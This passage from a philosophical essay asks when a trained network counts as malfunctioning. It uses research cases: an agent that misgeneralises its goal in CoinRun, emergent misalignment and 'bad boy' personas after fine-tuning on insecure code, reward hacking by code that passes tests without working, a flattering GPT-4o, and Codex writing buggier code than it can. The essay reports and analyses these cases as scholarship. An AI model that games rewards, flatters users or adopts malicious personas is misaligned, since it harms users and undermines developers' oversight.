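Their main example is a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case can cost a life, while a false alarm is an inconvenience, so suppose that doctors regard a missed case as 99 times as bad. Autor and colleagues compared two ways of taking this into account. In the first, they trained the network on the doctors' costs, by making errors about pneumonia count 99 times as heavily as other errors. In the second, they ignored the costs during training and adjusted the network's probabilities afterwards. With only two possible diagnoses, the adjustment is:

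adjusted probability = 99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)

Here q is the network's original probability of pneumonia. A probability of 1% becomes 50%, 10% becomes about 92%, and 50% becomes 99%. The system diagnoses pneumonia when the adjusted probability is above 50%, which happens whenever q is above 1%.

They judged both methods by the loss that the first method trains a network to reduce, which includes the 99-to-1 costs. They repeated the comparison with three other chest conditions and with two collections of ordinary photographs, each time making one class count 99 times as much as any other. The figures are averages over five training runs, and lower is better.

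| What counted 99 times as much | Trained on the costs | Adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, among 10 classes of photograph | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees, among 100 classes | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

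The adjusted networks did better in every row. The advantage was less consistent when Autor and colleagues scored the final diagnoses instead of the probabilities. For pneumonia the score rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but there was no average gain for an enlarged heart or infiltration.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things a network learns in training: what the scans reveal about each patient, and how to answer given what it knows. The 99-to-1 costs are right for choosing answers, but they leave little to gain from learning what the scans reveal.

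To see why, suppose as a simplified case that half of the patients are ill, and that a network could learn from the scans to sort them into two equal groups, one with 90% ill and the other with 10%. If p is the network's estimate of the probability that a patient is ill, the ordinary loss is −log(p) for an ill patient and −log(1 − p) for a healthy one. The cost-based loss multiplies the first by 1.98 and the second by 0.02, a ratio of 99 to 1.

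| What the network does | Ordinary loss | Cost-based loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone a probability of 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Gives everyone the best single probability | 0.693 (at 50%) | 0.056 (at 99%) |
| Sorts patients into the two groups | 0.325 | 0.039 |

The network can reduce the ordinary loss only by learning something from the scans. It can remove more than 90% of the cost-based loss without using the scans, by giving everyone a probability of 99%. Sorting the patients then reduces the cost-based loss by only another 0.017, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary loss. The size of the possible reduction affects how strongly each update changes the network, so training on the cost-based loss pushes it less towards learning from the scans.

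This is awkward for the view that a network's function is whatever training selected. On that view, keeping the doctors' costs low is the function of the network trained on those costs, but not of the other network, whose training ignored them. Yet after one line of arithmetic, the other network keeps the costs lower. The network trained on the costs does what training selected, so the third premise is true of it in a sense, but it does this less well than a similar network that anyone could have trained from the same scans. A hospital that knew this could justifiably expect the better result, and would then have grounds for calling the whole type dysfunctional.

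The finding covers two kinds of task, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that training on the costs might work better where early learning is very easy. Still, it shows that a bad result does not prove the developer chose the wrong goal.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues studied failures in which the reward was correct but the network still learned the wrong goal. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers designed to test how well trained agents handle unfamiliar levels. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The only reward was 10, for collecting the coin, which also ended the level. The layout varied between levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

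The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent still collected some coins, because a character that runs through a level will sometimes hit one by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The replication suggests that this small difference came from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, since it did not seek out the coin and, after passing it, continued to the right.

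This differs from an ordinary breakdown because the agent is still competent. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for the difference. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following fixed rules with no goal. An agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward but a goal explains its path better than fixed rules do. In a small grid world, one agent kept going to where its target had been during training, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another got stuck when its starting position changed, and the test gave a probability of only 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so nobody can yet use it on a large language model.

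When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to go after coins elsewhere too.

### What the coin agent was selected to do

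In the original training levels, an agent that went to the coin and an agent that went to the end would have earned the same rewards. If training selected for getting the coin, the agent fails to do what training selected once the coin moves, and the third premise is false. If training selected for going to the end, the agent still does this perfectly, and the premise is true. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by the game's designers, states the goal as "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". This doesn't settle which one training selected, because it mentions both the coin and the end.

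The same ambiguity arises for the toad, whose brain might be detecting flies or small dark moving things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, writing about a frog, concluded that we can't determine from selection which of the two its visual system has the function of detecting. We therefore can't say whether the frog has made a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the standard reply, that selection depends on causes, which is why it favoured hearts for pumping and not for their noise. Applied to CoinRun, this reply seems to imply that training selected for collecting the coin. The game gives a reward for collecting the coin and none for reaching the wall, so going to the end led to reward only because the coin was there.

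But the reply is insufficient, because selection often favours a whole chain of causes. Detecting small dark moving things helped frogs to catch them, and so to eat and survive. Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments has the same structure. They trained an agent in mazes, rewarding it for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. When the researchers tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had helped to earn the reward in training, so it was not a mere side effect like the noise of the heart.

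Karen Neander proposed a way to choose among the links in such a chain. A system can be selected only for sensitivities it has. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to how nutritious a thing is, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutrition. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has detected what its visual system is supposed to detect. A frog can still make mistakes. If a certain part of its brain is damaged, it will snap at an experimenter's hand or even at its own limbs.

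Neander's rule makes the CoinRun case depend on whether the agent responds to the coin, and the evidence suggests that it hardly does. The agent has an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates the remaining reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference to it. If the agent was equally insensitive to the coin during training, then training cannot have selected it for responding to coins. Training would have selected a tendency to go right, and collecting coins would have been merely the benefit of that tendency.

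Even "going to the end" can mean either moving right or reaching the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the end wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable to see whether the agent would stop there. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value being at the wall, and neither had learned the goal of getting the coin.

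Under Neander's rule, then, it is fairly clear what the agent's responses are for, but the coin still matters. A frog's visual system may have the function of responding to small dark moving things, while the larger system that includes its tongue and stomach has the function of feeding it. When the frog swallows a pellet, the visual system has performed its function, but the frog goes unfed. Likewise, the agent responds as training shaped it to respond but fails to get the coin, which earned those responses their reward in training. Selection supports both descriptions but does not settle which one should decide whether the agent is malfunctioning.

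The developer's intentions may not settle such a case either. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to go to a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, which excluded those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The researchers call this misgeneralisation only if the agent is supposed to collect lines and not gems. If the developer had only thought about yellow lines, choosing the gem would not violate any intention they had.

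More varied training can remove the ambiguity about which rule was rewarded. Once 2% of the levels have coins in other places, the agent sometimes earns nothing for running past the coin and 10 for stopping to get it, so the rewards clearly favour the coin. But the agent may still learn the other rule. In a further experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a small area around the corner, the agent still used the location as a guide, and it stopped doing so only when the area was quite large. In those intermediate mazes the cheese was sometimes away from the corner, and the agent earned a reward only for reaching the cheese. If an agent trained this way still ignores cheese elsewhere in the maze, it is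 much harder to argue that it is doing what training selected.

### Mismatch

Biologists recognise more possibilities than a thing working properly or having something wrong with it. In *Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017), Matthewson and Griffiths describe four ways things can go wrong for an organism, and Veit sets out their examples in *Biological normativity* (2021). Each of the four ways has a rough counterpart in trained networks.

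| What goes wrong | Example in an organism | Counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism fails | A strain of mouse has faulty receptors for a hormone that controls hunger, and becomes obese | A copying error changes a weight |
| A sound mechanism meets conditions outside those it was designed for | Male glow-worms cannot find mates near bright human settlements | The coin is in the middle of the level |
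| Conditions are harsh but not abnormal | A monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and produces few seeds | A scan is as murky as the worst ones in training |
| A reasonable bet turns out badly | A water flea produces spiky offspring because predators are common, and then the predators disappear | Training favours the simpler of two rules that fit the data, and the simpler one is wrong |

The glow-worms illustrate mismatch. Their way of finding mates does not work among electric lights, though nothing in them is broken. The coin agent and the X-ray reader at the new hospital also fit this description.

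We can also look at the same failures through the example of the water flea. Matthewson and Griffiths also mention that people born in cold climates develop fewer sweat glands, which can cause trouble if they move somewhere hot. Their bodies adapted to early conditions that turned out to be a poor guide to later ones. Training similarly adapts a network to its data. Whether we treat the finished agent or the training algorithm as the mechanism, the mechanism didn't break. The agent's failure is a mismatch, and the algorithm's adaptation to the data was a reasonable bet that went wrong.

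Calling the failure a mismatch has the advantage that we don't have to decide what exactly training selected. The philosopher Fred Dretske described bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into mud with little oxygen. Oxygen is deadly to them, and someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. The magnets have then failed if they are for finding mud without oxygen, but succeeded if they are for following the local magnetic field. A biologist can see that the bacteria are undamaged and that the bar magnet is the problem without choosing between these descriptions. Similarly, we can say that the coin agent has met conditions its training did not prepare it for, whether or not we decide that it was "for" getting coins.

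Philosophers disagree about whether a mismatch counts as a malfunction. In a reply to Matthewson and Griffiths, the philosopher Peter Schwartz objected that something can go wrong *for* an organism when there is nothing wrong *with* it, and that disease requires the second. He would accept only the failure of a mechanism. Veit defends the broader view, partly because biologists describe all four cases as something going wrong. Matthewson and Griffiths give carbon monoxide poisoning as a human example of an abnormal environment. The victim's body may be working as selection designed it to, yet a doctor would treat the victim as a patient.

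For networks, Schwartz's distinction seems more useful. A poisoned person needs help whatever the explanation, because the failure is bad for the person. Running past a coin is not obviously bad for the agent, and matters only because somebody wanted the coin. When a network's behavior is bad for its users, we can say so directly and keep "malfunction" for something wrong with the network. By the etiological standard, then, the coin agent has not malfunctioned, though it would have if, say, a corrupted weight had made it run left.

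### Misbehaviour that training never rewarded

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples after its general training. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later work produced it in models of different families and sizes, and with other kinds of harmful examples.

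*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, suggests how this may happen. The researchers used reinforcement learning on a version of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, rewarding some copies for insecure code and others for incorrect advice. In its reasoning, the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. The models rewarded for incorrect advice sometimes adopted a different character instead, such as a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or "an edgy persona". They did so on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the change.

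The third premise fails here. Training rewarded insecure code or incorrect advice on a particular set of tasks, but it did not reward misbehaviour elsewhere. The wider misbehaviour resembles the noise a heart makes, which is a by-product of something that selection favoured. A defender of the central argument therefore cannot say that the model is performing its function when it misbehaves this way.

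A by-product shows that the model is malfunctioning only if it prevents the model from doing something it is supposed to do. The noise a heart makes, for example, doesn't mean the heart is unhealthy. Answering a wide range of questions well is a good candidate for something the model is supposed to do, because the developer trained it to do this before the narrow training. If that earlier training made this one of the model's functions, the model now fails to perform it and so malfunctions even by the etiological standard.

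There is reason to think that the model's earlier function, giving good answers to ordinary questions, survives narrow training on insecure code. Some etiological theorists hold that a trait keeps its function through a period without variation as long as it remains useful, and good answers to ordinary questions were still useful while the model was being trained on insecure code. One could object that only recent selection counts, and that narrow training cancels the earlier function, much as a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. But selection gave the flippers a new function, whereas narrow training on code does not give the model a new function in conversations about other things, because it does not include them.

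A more serious objection is that the persona may have helped the model earn its reward. A model that plays a malicious character will write insecure code without learning a special rule about code. If training strengthened the persona because it produced rewarded answers, then training did select the persona, and the misbehaviour elsewhere is the same tendency in new conditions. The model would then be more like the coin agent.

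Some evidence supports this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found similar internal patterns in separately fine-tuned models, and that changing those patterns changed the models' behaviour. Its own tests ranked attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, and three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also cites work arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If so, training may produce a general bad character because that is the easiest way to get the narrow behaviour, much as the coin agent learned to go right because that was easier than learning about coins.

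The objection changes the explanation more than the verdict. Even if training selected the persona, it did so because the persona produced insecure code or bad advice, not because it gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions. A trait selected for one effect often has other effects that are not functions. The coin agent's training never gave it the ability to find coins in other places, whereas the fine-tuned model could answer ordinary questions properly until the narrow training interfered. The fine-tuned model is more like the obese mouse than the glow-worm because it has lost something it had.

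The model's answers to the unrelated questions also depend a great deal on its state before the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They could predict which ones from the model's internal responses to the questions before any narrow training. Rewards for insecure code could not have produced that pattern by themselves.

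Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data. At first, a handful of good examples appeared to correct the misaligned models almost at once. Much of this apparent correction depended on the length of the answers in the training data, and when the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They suggest that some of what people call emergent misalignment may reflect quirks of the data and tests.

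*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) raises the related problem that the usual scores change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It proposes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning, and reports the model's ability and coherence alongside them. The benchmark also pairs each harmful set of training examples with a harmless set of the same sort.

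These distinctions affect whether we can say a model has malfunctioned. If it already behaved badly on a question before fine-tuning, fine-tuning did not damage it. If it now gives bad advice on a topic close to the one it was trained on, one could argue that training selected this too. If it has become less coherent, something has gone wrong in the most ordinary sense. Only the remaining cases show a competent model misbehaving in ways that training caused but did not reward.

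A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not work. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), cited in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), reports that models trained to hack harmless tasks also became misaligned more widely. The hacking is a case of goal misspecification because it earned a high reward, but the wider misalignment earned none. The same model can therefore satisfy the third premise when it cheats on a test and violate it when it misbehaves in another conversation.

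Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) found that what a model learns depends on the training prompts as well as the rewarded answers. In *Inoculation Prompting* they report that if a prompt asks for an undesirable trait during training, the model can show less of that trait later, when nobody asks for it. One plausible explanation is that the same answer, such as insecure code, teaches a model to follow instructions if the prompt requested it and to behave maliciously if not, and these lessons carry over differently to other situations.

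### Which cases the argument covers

The central argument gives a different result for each kind of misalignment, even if we let training set the standard.

| Case | How the misbehaviour scored in training | If training sets the standard | If the developer's intentions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flattering GPT-4o | Well | Works as selected | Malfunctions |
| The coin agent with a moved coin | Never came up | Mismatch | Malfunctions, if the developer wanted the coin wherever it was |
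| Emergent misalignment | Never scored | Malfunctions, if earlier training still counts | Malfunctions, unless the developer wanted a misaligned model |

Only the flattering model clearly satisfies the third premise, and its developer can answer that the rewards were a mistake. OpenAI had said in writing that it did not want flattery, then rewarded it by accident and withdrew the model within days. Anyone who calls that model sound has to treat the mistaken rewards as a better guide to its purpose than everything else OpenAI said and did about it.

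## Users' expectations as the standard

Once a network is trained, its users may put it to a use its developers did not intend. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) in which putting a machine to a new use changes what counts as an error, although nothing inside the machine changes.

An American company builds a drinks machine to accept US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, but so do some worthless metal discs, and accepting those is an error. Someone then ships the machine to Panama. For years American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboa from the same stock as the US quarter, with the same metal, weight, thickness and diameter, so the machine accepts both coins equally readily. Accepting a quarter-balboa was an error in the United States, but in Panama it is correct and accepting a US quarter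 is the error.

Moving the machine to Panama does not by itself change the standard. Dennett says that if the holder of Panama's Pepsi franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, the first balboa it accepts is a correct detection. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance does not count as a detection, and later ones count only after someone who could put the machine to use has recognised what it can do.

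This example supports only a limited conclusion. Customers use the machine as well as the franchise holder, and accepting a metal disc is an error even though the customer who put it in is happy to get a drink. The machine in the example also does its new job well. If the franchise holder had bought it to accept a coin too large for the slot, we would probably say he had bought the wrong machine.

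The X-ray reader's job could change in the same way if a librarian began using it to sort old scans by hospital, which it does perfectly for hospitals A and B. But the doctors at the new hospital want it to do a job it can't do, so they need another reason for saying it has failed them.

### Plans that designers give to users

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, connect use to design through the "use plan", a series of actions, including handling objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. A plan for making coffee, for example, includes putting water in the pot and grounds in the filter. On their view, designing is mainly constructing such a plan and communicating it to other people. Describing a new object to use in the plan is secondary, and some designers never need to do it.

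Their definition of function says when a person can justifiably ascribe a function to a thing. A doctor at the new hospital can justifiably say that the X-ray reader is for detecting lung disease if and only if:

1. She believes that the reader can detect the disease, and that the plan (take a scan, run the reader, act on the output) will help her to diagnose patients partly because of this ability.
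2. She can justify these beliefs, for instance by citing the developer's test results.
3. She received the plan from its designer, along with testimony that the designer holds these beliefs too. (Designers meet this condition by passing the plan and the testimony on.)

The doctor can meet all of these conditions even though the reader detects nothing, because they require a justified belief in its ability, not the ability itself. So a thing can have a function that it cannot perform.

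One might object that the doctor stops meeting the first condition when she finds out about the hospital's mark, and it would be odd for a device to lose its function when its owner discovers that it doesn't work. But Houkes and Vermaas can describe the failure in another way. They call use proper if it follows a socially institutionalised plan, which typically comes from recognised designers, and effective if the plan is a rational way to reach the goal. Malfunction is possible because use can be proper without being effective. A doctor who follows the instructions and gets five right answers in ten has used the reader properly but not effectively, whether or not she knows why.

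The plan also helps to show when a failure is the user's fault. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, imagines a driver who replaces her car with one that is identical except for its catalytic converter. She keeps using leaded fuel, which clogs the converter, and complains about the car's performance. The dealer can reply that she used the car incorrectly, but only if she could have known to change her fuel. Likewise, the X-ray developer could say that the new hospital used the reader incorrectly if it had told buyers to use it only on scans from A and B. It could not say so if it had told them nothing, because the hospital would have been following the only plan it had.

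One object can belong to several plans. Houkes and Vermaas point out that the same aspirin tablet is a painkiller when taken for a headache and a blood thinner when taken as part of a daily low dose. A language model belongs to far more plans than aspirin, since people use it to translate, study and write programs. It may malfunction as a translator while working properly as a programming aid. Houkes and Vermaas say that mobile phones play a role in many definite plans, "or none clearly", which applies even more to a chat window where people are invited to ask anything.

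Users make plans too. Gardeners discovered that beer keeps slugs away from vegetables and told one another, without help from the brewers. Houkes counts these gardeners as designers, because anyone can take the role of designer. Someone who writes a prompt that makes a language model act as a chess coach and posts it online is therefore also a designer. But if the coach suggests illegal moves, the model is not necessarily malfunctioning, just as beer that fails to stop slugs is not bad beer. Houkes says that society and the law give priority to professional designers' plans, even though an amateur's plan may work very well.

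### Established use

The philosopher Beth Preston gives designers less authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she holds that artifacts have both proper functions and system functions. The proper function of plates is to hold food, because people have kept making plates for that purpose and the plates have served it. A system function is a role a thing plays in some present arrangement, as when a plate catches water under a pot plant or a stack of plates presses moisture out of tofu. Only a failure to perform the proper function seems to count as a malfunction, so a plate too flat to catch water from a pot plant may still be a good plate.

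Preston argues that designers' intentions are not an independent source of functions. People intend to make plates because they live among plates, and nobody could intend to put a plate under a pot plant in a culture that lacked either. In *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype*, Preston accepts that there would be no artifacts without designers, makers and users in general, but she thinks it difficult to show that any particular person's intentions are necessary. Allen notes, in a review with the same title as Preston's book *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, that she also stresses that almost any use of artifacts is partly collaborative. One person's habit of putting a plate under a plant therefore doesn't change what plates are for.

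This is a form of selection, but unlike selection during training, it happens over a product's history, as people keep, copy or improve earlier products of the same kind because those products served someone. If hospitals buy chest X-ray readers, and developers improve them, because earlier ones helped to find disease, then such readers are for finding disease. The reader at the new hospital malfunctions by this standard, even though its training favoured following the mark. The doctors can judge this without asking what its developer intended.

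The difficulty is that people sometimes keep making things that have never worked, such as the talismans they have long made to ensure fertility. Ensuring fertility seems to be what the talismans are for, but past success can't explain why people keep making them. Preston calls functions like this phantom functions.

Networks could have phantom functions too. Suppose every chest X-ray reader on the market had scored well by following hospital marks. Hospitals would have bought them to detect disease, and developers would have copied the most successful ones, although none had ever detected any. A strict reading of this history implies that the readers' function is to follow marks. A defender of established use could reply that the buyers' belief in the readers was enough to give them the function of detecting disease. But that would make the function depend on what people believe and want,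 which Preston's account was meant to avoid.

New products raise a different problem because they have no history of use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on an account like Preston's, either a failed prototype of a new kind has no function, or its function has to come from the designer's intentions as an exception. Established use is therefore a better standard for chest X-ray readers, which hospitals have used for years, than for a kind of AI product released last month. An established practice can also be a bad one, as critics say of some recommender systems.

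### What people say a thing is for

Psychologists have tested whether people judge an object by its original design or by its current use. In 2001 Adee Matan and Susan Carey published experiments in which they described objects made by one person for one purpose and used by another person for a different one. One object was made for brewing tea but used for watering flowers. Adults and six-year-olds mostly went by the maker's intention and called it a teapot, but four-year-olds did not do so consistently.

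Design seems to matter less when people know more about the object. In 2004 Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman published experiments with short stories about objects such as an improvised mop. They varied whether someone had made the object on purpose, whether its physical structure suited the job, and what the user was trying to do and actually did with it. People's judgments of function depended much more on the structure and the user's actions than on the design history. One explanation is that people treat an object's design as evidence of what it can do, and need that evidence less when they can see for themselves.

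People do not always name things by their intended function either. In experiments by Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people would not call something a chair if its form was strange enough, even if its maker meant it for sitting on, but they did call something a chair if it looked like one and its maker meant it as a plant stand. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued that people infer what a maker intended from an object's form and use. Malt and Sloman later found that whether the maker's intentions matter depends on the purpose of the conversation.

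These results give some support to original design as the default, at least among adults who know little else about an object. They are weaker evidence about malfunction, since asking what an object is, or what it is for, differs from asking whether it is broken. The objects were also mostly simple, with shapes that give a fair idea of what they can do, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a network's weights that it detects disease. If people rely on design because they lack better evidence, they may rely on it even more with networks, and therefore rely more on what developers tell them.

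### Predicting, wanting and being entitled

To "expect" something can mean to predict it, to want it, or to be entitled to it. After a month with the X-ray reader, a doctor at the new hospital predicts that its next output will be "ill", whoever the patient is. She wants the right answer, and she would also like the reader to find broken ribs. If the developer led her to believe that the reader would be right nine times in ten, she may be entitled to that accuracy.

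Users' expectations can set the standard only if users are entitled to have them. Floridi and colleagues similarly judge a thing by what one can justifiably expect of its type. The doctor's prediction cannot be the standard, because the reader does exactly what she predicts, which is her complaint. If predictions set the standard, a machine would stop malfunctioning once everyone was used to its failures. What she wants cannot be the standard either, because the reader does not malfunction by missing broken ribs when nobody told her it would find them.

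A user's reasons for an expectation can change over time. Houkes observes that people who have just bought a car would probably say it will get them to work because its makers designed it to. After five years, they would cite their own experience instead. The doctors at hospitals A and B likewise have experience with the reader, but those at the new hospital have only the developer's word.

That word may help less than it appears to. A buyer who knew how much more common the disease was at A than at B could have worked out that identifying the hospital was enough to produce the reader's score. That buyer had good reason to ask for a test at a third hospital, but one who saw only the words "90% accurate" did not.

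Two hospitals with the same reader, similar patients and equally poor results could therefore be entitled to different things because they had read different brochures. It seems strange that whether a machine malfunctions should depend on a brochure. One remedy is to ask what a reasonable buyer would expect instead of what a particular buyer read, and courts have developed tests of this kind for defective products. But any such remedy moves the standard further from the users. What they are entitled to depends on what other people have told them and on how similar products usually perform.

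### Advertised claims

Houkes counts commercials among the ways designers communicate use plans, since commercials often show people using a product's new features. Many buyers take more notice of these ads than of the manual, so advertising can create an expectation that the engineers never meant to satisfy.

In "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that debates about AI too often assume that the systems work. One of their examples is MIDAS, a system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. They sorted failures into several groups, including impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear only after release, and false or exaggerated claims about what a system can do.

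Epic, a company that makes medical records software, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on their own hospital's patients that found an AUC of 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. The tool missed about two thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Epic's figures may have been accurate for the hospitals that supplied its data, but a hospital that bought the tool because of those figures would have found that it performed much worse than Epic had led it to expect.

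In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate on general writing. According to the commission, the tool's model had been trained only to classify academic writing.

Suppose the people who built such a detector intended it only for academic writing, and it handles academic writing well. Judged by their intentions, it is the wrong tool for a blog post, but judged by the advertisement, it is a bad detector. It is clearer to say that it works for academic writing and fails as the general detector the company sold. The company can fix this by improving the detector or withdrawing the claim. Withdrawing the claim would leave the detector unchanged, but this does not show that only the advertisement was at fault and the detector never malfunctioned. The drinks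 machine in Panama also went from making errors to getting things right without any change inside it.

Some claims entitle buyers to nothing in particular. If a company calls its model "revolutionary", nobody can say which outputs would break the promise. Even when a claim is specific, what buyers already know also matters. Houkes mentions lawsuits over "light" cigarettes, where the manufacturers' duty to disclose that these were as harmful as other cigarettes has to be weighed against smokers' responsibility for their own health and common knowledge about smoking. He thinks use plans can help analyse such cases but do not make them easy to decide.

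AI companies often warn users that answers may be wrong. A sensible user who reads such a warning won't expect perfection, but the warning does little to offset a precise claim. A buyer can believe both the warning and a claim that a detector is 98% accurate, and would then expect it to be wrong about two texts in every hundred, not 47.

Other claims are impossible to satisfy. A company might, for example, sell a program for identifying future murderers from photographs of babies. An informed buyer has no reason to expect it to work, so it does not fall short of any justified expectation. Its supposed function is a phantom one, like that of the talismans. A buyer who trusted the company can still justly complain about the company, but calling the program broken would wrongly suggest that it could be fixed.

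### A test based on what the user would prefer

Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) proposed a test that starts from what the user would prefer, not from what the user is entitled to. Their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an early programming model that OpenAI had trained on public code. The largest version solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with a single attempt at each.

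Under the test, a model is misaligned with a user if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and the model is capable of both:

- outputting A instead
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Capable" includes hidden abilities. For example, a model is capable of a task if researchers can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, or by training it further on far less data than it first learned from, as long as this draws out an existing ability instead of adding a new one. Chen and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions for misalignment, so a model that does not meet them could still be misaligned.

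They suspected that Codex would fail the test because it had learned to continue code in the manner of whatever came before. If the earlier code was full of mistakes, Codex might add more, even if it could do better. To find out, they ran this experiment:

1. They chose 30 programming problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one.
2. They then gave Codex 158 problems. Before each one they placed three examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples.
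3. In some prompts they added an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.
4. They ran Codex's answers through tests to see whether the code worked.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

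Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned. Its results after correct examples showed that it could write better code, which is good evidence for the first condition. The evidence for the second is weaker, because they assumed that a little further training would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code, and inferred from this that it could tell when a user did not want bugs. They also considered whether seeing buggy examples had left Codex unable to write good code, but thought this unlikely to explain much because its training data contained plenty of poor code with similar bugs.

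The test does not depend on what the developer intended. If OpenAI wanted Codex to help programmers, the extra bugs were also a malfunction by the standard of OpenAI's intentions. If OpenAI had wanted Codex to imitate faithfully how people write code, the bugs would have been correct by that standard, but Codex would still have been misaligned with a user who wanted working code. By the standard of training history, Codex did nothing wrong, because its training favoured continuing bad code with more bad code.

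A network that cannot do what its developer intended malfunctions on the intention-based account, but under the Codex test, a model's failure at a problem beyond its ability does not show that it is misaligned with anyone.

This can separate two networks that give the same answers. An X-ray reader that ignores the lungs completely cannot detect the disease, so it does not meet the conditions for misalignment. The stripped-down reader, with a weight of 0.28 on the shadow and 0.67 on the mark, also follows the mark every time. But if someone covers the mark so that it counts as 0, the output becomes 0.28 × shadow, which is positive when the shadow is present and negative when it is absent. The network then follows the shadow, which is a much better guide at the new hospital.

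Covering the corner of a scan draws out an ability that the network already had, though it is not quite the same as rewording a prompt. The stripped-down reader could have given the doctors better answers, and it could tell fairly well which patients should get which answer, so it is arguably misaligned with the doctors. The distinction is useful in practice because the hospital could fix this reader by covering the corner of each scan, while the other reader would need new training.

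### Requests that the developer forbids

The Codex test gives an awkward result when a user wants something the developer forbids. Suppose someone asks a language model how to break into a neighbour's email account. The model can explain how and can recognise what the user wants, but it refuses. The user would prefer an explanation, so by this test the model is misaligned with this user. That may be the right description, but it doesn't mean the model has malfunctioned, just as a drinks machine hasn't malfunctioned when it rejects a customer's metal disc.

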